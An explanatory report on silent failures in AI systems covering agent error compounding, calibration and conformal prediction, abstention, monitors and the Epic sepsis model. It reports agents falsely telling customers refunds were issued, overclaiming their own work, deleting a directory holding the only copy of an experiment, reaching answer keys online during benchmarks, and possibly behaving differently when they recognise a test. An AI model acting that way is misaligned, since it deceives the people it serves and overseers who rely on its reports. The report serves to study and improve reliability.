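Errors tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time if the step before it was right, and 40% of the time if the step before it was wrong. For agents that operated a computer, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this gap may arise because hard tasks produce errors throughout. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors compound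 less when a model is given less of its own history, which suggests that past mistakes do cause new ones. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), this can happen when an early error stays in the agent's tables, notes or plans. Later steps use these records as if they were correct, so the final result can be consistent but wrong.

Agents often do not recover from a first mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent never solved the task in 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When no error message appeared, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These figures exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who read only the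 end would have missed the failure.

An AI agent can cause damage during a run that is scored as successful. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

An agent's own closing report often doesn't reveal that it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service. In 36% of them, the agent told the customer it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed it had not.

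### Eight weeks of failures in one system

Benchmark runs are too short to show how long a failure can survive in everyday use. Wu's record covers eight weeks of one assistant's operation and sorts its 22 incidents by cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A model left out one line of its reply, and every later field moved up by one |
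| Software swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner as a generic "bad gateway" message |
| A model turned bad input into plausible text | 4 | An old alert in the chat history led the model to invent repair instructions |
| Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

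Only four of the 22 incidents involved a language model making something up. Most of the others could have happened in a system without AI, though a language model in the final step can make the result more convincing.

The unit tests missed almost all of these failures, but the system also had a daily audit with hundreds of checks. Wu examined whether the audit, as it stood beforehand, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It could not have fully prevented any, though it might have given partial warning of two. This result is partly due to selection, because a failure that the audit had prevented would never have entered the record. In 12 cases, no check covered the problem because nobody had thought of that type of problem. The checks that Wu added afterwards were at least partly successful at blocking repeats in 13 of the 15 cases.

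People reading the output had found most of the failures, so an obvious next step was to automate that reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the sequel to Wu's study, describes a program that inspects the assistant's output as a user would. The program itself failed silently ten times during development. In two of those failures, it confidently identified the wrong part of the system as the cause.

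Larger studies cover more systems, but each has a limitation. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks, but it covers only software security. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They counted only failures that the developer objected to, so they missed those that nobody noticed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites their finding that agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.6% of the episodes. Rahman and colleagues provide the best independent check on Wu, because their annotators looked for mistakes whether or not anyone had complained. However, their runs come from benchmarks, so they cannot show how long a failure would last in a working system.

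### What better models have changed

Newer language models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary requests. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-turn requests from WildChat and had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. Opus 4.6 also annotated the answers, which may have exaggerated the improvement, but the fall is large. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers and could object to them.

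Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that people might stop checking facts once AI is right often enough. If the failure rate fell from 41.7% to 10% and users stopped checking altogether, fewer errors would get past them than before, unless they had been catching more than 76% of errors. But this calculation counts errors rather than harm, and people may give more serious work to a system they no longer check.

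The evidence for agents is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of problems declined over time, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not seem safer in this respect. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models from the same families. In Advani's data, a reasoning model from the Qwen family falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of the eight models. Its written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 13%, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

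Greater capability does less to prevent silent failures from the other causes. A classifier with two labels has to choose one of them, however accurate it is, and a more powerful classifier can learn a shortcut just as easily if the training data contain one. If software records a failure as zero, a model later in the pipeline receives that value however good the model is.

Feedback from outside the model seems to make a large difference. In Rahman and colleagues' study, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error. Agents that operated a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they got less useful feedback. Similarly, Advani found that false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom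 tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Telecom was the only setting of this kind, so something else about its tasks may explain part of the difference. The hospital's scan program gets no comparable feedback on the scans it clears.

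## Can a system be made to say when it is likely to be wrong?

The hospital's scan program could help its users without outside feedback if it gave each label a confidence score and wrong labels tended to get low scores. Many systems already produce confidence scores. The quality of these scores depends on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A score can be perfect on one and worthless on the other.

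### Measuring a confidence score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, evaluators usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

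ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, confₘ is their average confidence, and accₘ is the share of them that are right. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the ECE does not show that the system is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

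Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the AUC applied to right and wrong answers:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. If *p*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then:

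Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the sum, but one given with 60% confidence adds only 0.36.

The invented X-ray systems A and B show how the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose A's stated confidence matches its accuracy in each group, at 62.5% for the cases it flags and 99.8% for the others. B, which flags nothing, states 99% confidence every time. The table also includes a version of A that always states its average accuracy.

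| | A with flags | A without flags | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 62.5% or 99.8% | Always 98% | Always 99% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. But B's score is useless for finding errors, because it is the same for the 100 wrong answers as for the 9,900 right ones. A's flags improve its Brier score, but B still ranks first because it makes half as many errors. A hospital that wants to know whether the warnings work therefore has to measure discrimination separately.

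Good discrimination is not enough either. A system that stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its users would probably ignore the difference. Developers can correct this through recalibration, which replaces each score with the share of answers at that score that were right in a set of cases with known answers. Recalibration cannot make B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because B gives every answer the same score.

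### Declining to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence score is low, passing the case to a person or a fallback. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers. If A abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, its coverage falls to 95.2% and the error rate among its answers falls from 2% to 0.2%. With a more finely graded score, raising the cut-off further would usually lower both coverage and the error rate. B would answer either every case or none, whatever the cut-off.

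The right cut-off depends on what errors and abstentions cost. With the earlier figures for a second reading and a missed tumour, the program should clear a scan alone only when it is more than 99.96% likely to be right. Its scores must therefore be very well calibrated. If the program were right only 99.8% of the time when it gave a score of 99.96%, it would miss five times as many tumours as the hospital expected, but the ECE would be only 0.0016.

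Someone also has to deal with the cases the system declines. If most of the declined scans come from an old machine at one clinic, that clinic's patients will wait longer for their results.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the hospital wants this to happen for at least 95% of scans, which is an error target of 5%. The procedure has four steps:

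1. Collect 999 scans that the program did not train on and whose true labels doctors have established.
2. Give each scan a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true label.
3. Sort the misfit scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new scan, work out the misfit score of both possible labels and keep every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

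If the cut-off is 0.70, the program keeps any label it gives a probability of at least 30%. A scan with 98% for "clear" and 2% for "suspicious" gets only the label "clear". A scan with 60% and 40% gets both labels, and a radiologist reads it.

The cut-off is the 950th score because the new scan brings the total to 1,000. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its true label's misfit score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. For *n* calibration cases and an error target α, the position of the cut-off is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method's great attraction is that this guarantee holds even if the program is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor program returns both labels more often.

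However, the guarantee is an average over all scans. Coverage, meaning how often the set contains the truth, could be 98.9% for nine-tenths of patients and 60% for the rest, and still average about 95%. The problem is worse for rare conditions. If one scan in 100 shows a tumour, a program that labelled every scan "clear" would be right 99% of the time and satisfy the guarantee while missing every tumour. The hospital can repeat the procedure separately for tumour cases or for a group of patients, but it then needs enough labelled cases of each kind and has to know in advance which groups matter.

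Even when the 95% guarantee holds, more than 5% of the single labels can be wrong. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all the errors fall on the other scans. If 40% of scans get both labels and the overall error rate is 5%, then 8.3% of the scans with a single label are wrong.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when the data the system receives in use differ from the data used for calibration. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the new scans may no longer be equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The program would still produce sets that looked the same, with nothing to show that the 95% no longer applied.

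### Why language models guess

A language model can write "I don't know" when asked for a date, but it often writes a wrong date instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to both the statistics of training and the way developers grade models. A model first learns to predict text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will answer at least about 20% of questions about birthdays wrongly after this stage.

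Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state the scoring rule in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

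*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. When *t* is 0, the rule becomes ordinary grading and guessing is always worthwhile.

In a later article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple safety check on four models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. The shares below follow from the average scores they report for questions that did not state the scoring rule:

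| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented many wrong answers but also some right ones, so all four models would look worse if judged by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, whatever the penalty.

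Stating the rule did not eliminate overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the check, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when using a model in practice.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model may abstain often regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold *t* at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

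The models were already abstaining on more than 90% of questions, so there was little room for an increase. But without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when *t* rose, although it should have risen too. The models also barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, which suggests that poor estimates of their own accuracy were not the only problem. Moon cites a related result from *I-CALM* (2026), in which credit for abstaining affected models' behaviour much more than the penalty for errors did.

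Training helped, but its effect could depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained one model to abstain when its confidence was below the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer at least 93%. A hospital that relied on such a model to abstain could lose this protection when a user asked for a short reply.

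Ordinary software can instead decide whether to give the model's answer. The model answers every question and is then prompted separately to judge whether its answer is true. The software recalibrates the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is below *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. The models that could write "I abstain" answered 7% and got 82% of those right, but scored lower overall because they answered so few. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. When Moon calibrated the method on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, even this distribution shift made it score worse at 0.75 than declining every question.

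A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative but needs correction. For four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated internal probabilities. The comparison favours the internal probabilities because only they were recalibrated. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the internal probabilities.

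Moon's results may not apply to the largest models, which differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports that in June the rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a smaller open model. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2% for an unreleased Google model on an updated version of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold matters because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

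If the updated version defines the rate in the same way, a model with that rate that answered half the questions correctly would answer only about 2% incorrectly. This supports the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. However, summarising a consultation is very different from answering quiz questions, because one omission can matter and there may be no single point at which to abstain.

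### What users infer from the wording

A good confidence score inside a model does not help users if the text fails to convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. The participants saw the answers with explanations but not the model's internal probabilities.

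When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they usually overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information that could have warned people of errors. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

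Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

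Even so, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but lacked the expertise to find a better one. A radiologist might do better after the same warning. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Readers may also take a citation as a sign that an answer is sound. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions. Web search cut the model's rate of reference errors, such as citing sources that do not exist, from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of errors in which the source did not support the claim from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checked that the source existed would miss most of the remaining errors.

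### Monitors outside the system

If a system's own confidence is unreliable, engineers can add a separate monitor, such as an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how far each input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance is too great. The detector could stop the scan program from labelling a photograph of a cat "clear". But it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, so it would miss a faint tumour on an otherwise ordinary scan and might flag an unusual scan that the program read correctly.

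Other monitors look for signs of error inside a language model as it writes. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) found no usable warning before wrong answers in two of three small models. In the third, a signal appeared 57 word fragments before the model settled on its answer, but the detection rate fell from 100% to 34% when the model chose its words with some randomness. The evidence is limited because it comes from three small models and a detection method whose details are available only on request. Still, it suggests that a monitor developed for one model may not work on another.

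A fallback controller removes the need to judge whether the AI is right. A complex AI system normally controls the machine, but a much simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers can verify, can take over. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety and switches to it just before that becomes impossible.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. Allowing half a second for the brakes to respond adds another 10 metres. The monitor must take over when an obstacle is about 43 metres away, whatever the AI is planning to do. This works only if the sensors detect the obstacle and there is a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft, for instance, cannot stop in mid-air. The scan program's obvious fallback is a radiologist, but the decision to call one can't be based on a measured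 distance.

A disagreement alarm compares two sources that should give the same answer. Boeing's 737 MAX had two vanes that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that relied on one vane at a time pushed the nose down after that vane gave false readings. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two vanes disagreed. But the alert worked only on aircraft with a display sold as an optional extra, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019), and most aircraft did not have that display.

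Boeing's engineers had discovered the problem in 2017. AINonline's *Boeing describes why Max did not carry disagree alert* (2019) reports that the company took no further action because it judged safety unaffected, and that it told the US aviation regulator only after the first crash. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) maintains that none of the company's recommended pilot actions depended on the alert. A working alert might therefore not have saved either flight. But on most of these aircraft, pilots who saw no alert could not conclude that the vanes agreed. A monitor has to be tested in every configuration people use, for example by feeding it readings that should set it off.

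### Shared blind spots

Even a disagreement alarm that works as designed can add little if both sources make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital runs a second program alongside system B and sends every disagreement to a radiologist. Each program makes 100 errors in 10,000 X-rays, and there are only two possible labels. If the errors are independent, both programs should be wrong on the same X-ray about once. They will disagree on about 198 X-rays, and the radiologist will see about 99 of B's 100 errors.

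Now suppose both programs learned from the same scans, so they share 80 errors. They disagree in only 40 cases, and 80 of B's errors go undetected. The hospital sees fewer alarms than before and could easily take this as good news.

The safety check Kalai and colleagues tested has this weakness because it compares a model with itself. About a third of GPT-5's wrong answers passed the check, as did about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. The model probably made many of these mistakes both times. Using a model from another company may help, but two models can learn the same false claim from the same websites or receive the same damaged file from the same loading software.

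A monitor's most important feature is access to different information from the system it checks. When an agent reports that it has issued a refund, querying the payment database is a better check than asking a second language model to read the report. If a tumour left no visible trace on the first image given to the scan program, a blood test or a later scan could still reveal it, but a second program reading the same image could not.

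## How far apart are reported and actual reliability?

A hospital that buys a scan program, or a monitor to check one, usually starts from the seller's figures. These figures give the system's reported reliability, which is how well it did on a particular test. Its actual reliability is how well it does on the hospital's own patients. The two can differ widely even if the seller tested the system honestly.

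### How a test score comes to mislead

Test data are often easier than the cases a system handles in use. Suppose the scan program finds 97% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. In the developer's test set, 90% of the tumours are large, so the program finds 93.3% overall. At a screening clinic where half the tumours are small, the same program finds 78.5%. The clinic could predict the lower figure only if the developer had published separate results for large and small tumours.

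The answers used for marking may also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Such errors can make a system look worse than it is. For example, an agent that confidently and correctly solves a task with a wrong key seems both inaccurate and overconfident. Most agents' calibration scores improved once Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks.

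A model may also have seen the test questions during training. If it has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can work out 60% of the rest, it will score 68% but answer only 60% of users' new questions correctly. An agent with web access can look up the answers during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for Rabanser and colleagues' results, describes the researchers' audit of their own software for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. They found many cases of agents going straight to an online copy of the answers. Agents could also have opened a file containing the correct answers. The researchers have since closed both routes.

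Most benchmarks run each task only once, so luck affects the score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once but only 12 (14%) every time, and its average run passed 19%. A developer could therefore report any of these three percentages as the agent's success rate. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores depended on which run had been saved. If a developer makes several attempts and publishes the best one, the published score will probably be higher than the next user's result.

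Language models can sometimes recognise a test, for example from artificial details in the prompt. Some file paths in the GAIA software contained the benchmark's name until the audit. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its score does not describe its behaviour in use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Repeating the test does not solve this, since the model may recognise it every time.

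### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure what a single accuracy score leaves out. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model read the records and looked for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. From all this, Rabanser and colleagues calculated 12 metrics in four dimensions:

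| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, follow the same order and cost the same | Outcomes varied a lot; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with faults and new formats; rewording still caused large drops for some |
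| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation could do | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The outcome consistency of a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task run five times scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An early draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, until four readers independently noticed the mistake.

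Agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, which affects how people can use them. If an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. If it instead has a 60% chance of solving any given task, its users can't learn this because the failures follow no pattern. Over many runs, the first agent would score 1 for consistency and the second 0.04.

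Repeated use also makes at least one failure more likely. An agent with a 90% chance of success in each run will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), provided the runs are independent. That figure is higher if the 90% is an average over tasks of varying difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. If every task had been equally difficult, that chance would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the 61% average does not show.

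Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench gives an agent a fixed set of tools and fewer ways to go wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

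The results on discrimination matter most for silent failures. On average across the two benchmarks, the tracker's most accurate agent solved 80% of tasks but had an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding the 20% it got wrong. Better calibration would not solve this, just as it did not for system B.

### How small are the gains?

The tracker gives detailed results for individual models. Two of its pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison of two OpenAI models on the customer-service tasks:

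| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with a broken rule | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The gain in reliability looks small as a rise of 0.08, but it closed 42% of the gap to a perfect score, which is similar to the 48% fall in the failure rate. On GAIA, however, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor, though both were more accurate, according to the tracker. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA across the four consistency metrics. An agent that looks dependable on structured tasks may therefore be much less dependable on open-ended ones.

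How the scores are defined also affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from accuracy, but their predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always stated 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Some of the improvement in reliability may therefore just be improved accuracy, which makes the lack of progress on GAIA more striking. The consistency score can have the opposite effect, because an agent that fails almost every time counts as highly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, so older models had less room to improve on this metric than their accuracy suggests.

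Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score can hide one too. To calculate it, they multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of customer-service runs, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale up to 1, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. An airline that saw only this score might not realize that the agent had broken a rule in about one run in 16.

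Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each model with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. The language model that judged safety may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Where possible, the researchers switched off the random element in how a model chooses its words, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

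### Would greater capability be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues think that reliability needs separate attention because current agents are too far from perfect. Some people argue that reliability will simply follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that solves every task, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence each time. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of the remaining failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this.

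They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, because agents would have reached perfect reliability in about three years if the trend at the time had continued in a straight line. They expect progress to slow down instead, because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Neither forecast has much evidence behind it, and AI has improved quickly on many tasks that once looked difficult.

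*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a partial test because it studied agents that had nearly mastered their benchmark. They succeeded in 93% of runs, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as the capability argument would predict. But their average stated confidence was 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished right results from wrong ones better than chance. If such an agent handled 10,000 refunds with the same success rate, about 700 would go wrong, and its confidence scores would not help staff find them.

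A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time, but an airline that lets the same agent issue refunds on its own has nobody to catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want the required level of reliability to rise with the agent's autonomy. In some work, such as brainstorming, high consistency can be a drawback.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

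One well-documented gap between a seller's figures and independent ones comes from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Fierce Healthcare reported the main results in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's documentation and other data it had reported put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, which was within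 Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 33% of patients who developed sepsis and 17% of those who did not.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model therefore flagged about 840 of these cases and missed about 1,700. It also raised about 6,100 false alarms, so only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The absence of an alert was not very reassuring either, because 5% of unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Andrew Wong, the first author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model added little to usual clinical practice despite its frequent alerts.

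MedCity News also wrote that the model had classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which confuses the AUC with accuracy. At the hospital's threshold, the model classified about 80% of patients correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. None of these percentages measures how often an alert is correct.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Epic's figures differed from the study's partly because the two sides measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes. These codes record what a hospital charges for and give little information about when a patient became ill. Epic's figures could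 therefore accurately describe its own test and still mislead a hospital that wanted an early warning.

The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model can gain accuracy this way without giving the doctor any new information. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so neither Michigan's result nor Epic's was typical of every hospital.

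Epic released a second version in 2022. It no longer relies on billing codes, since Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

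| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC that Epic reported | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC in the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
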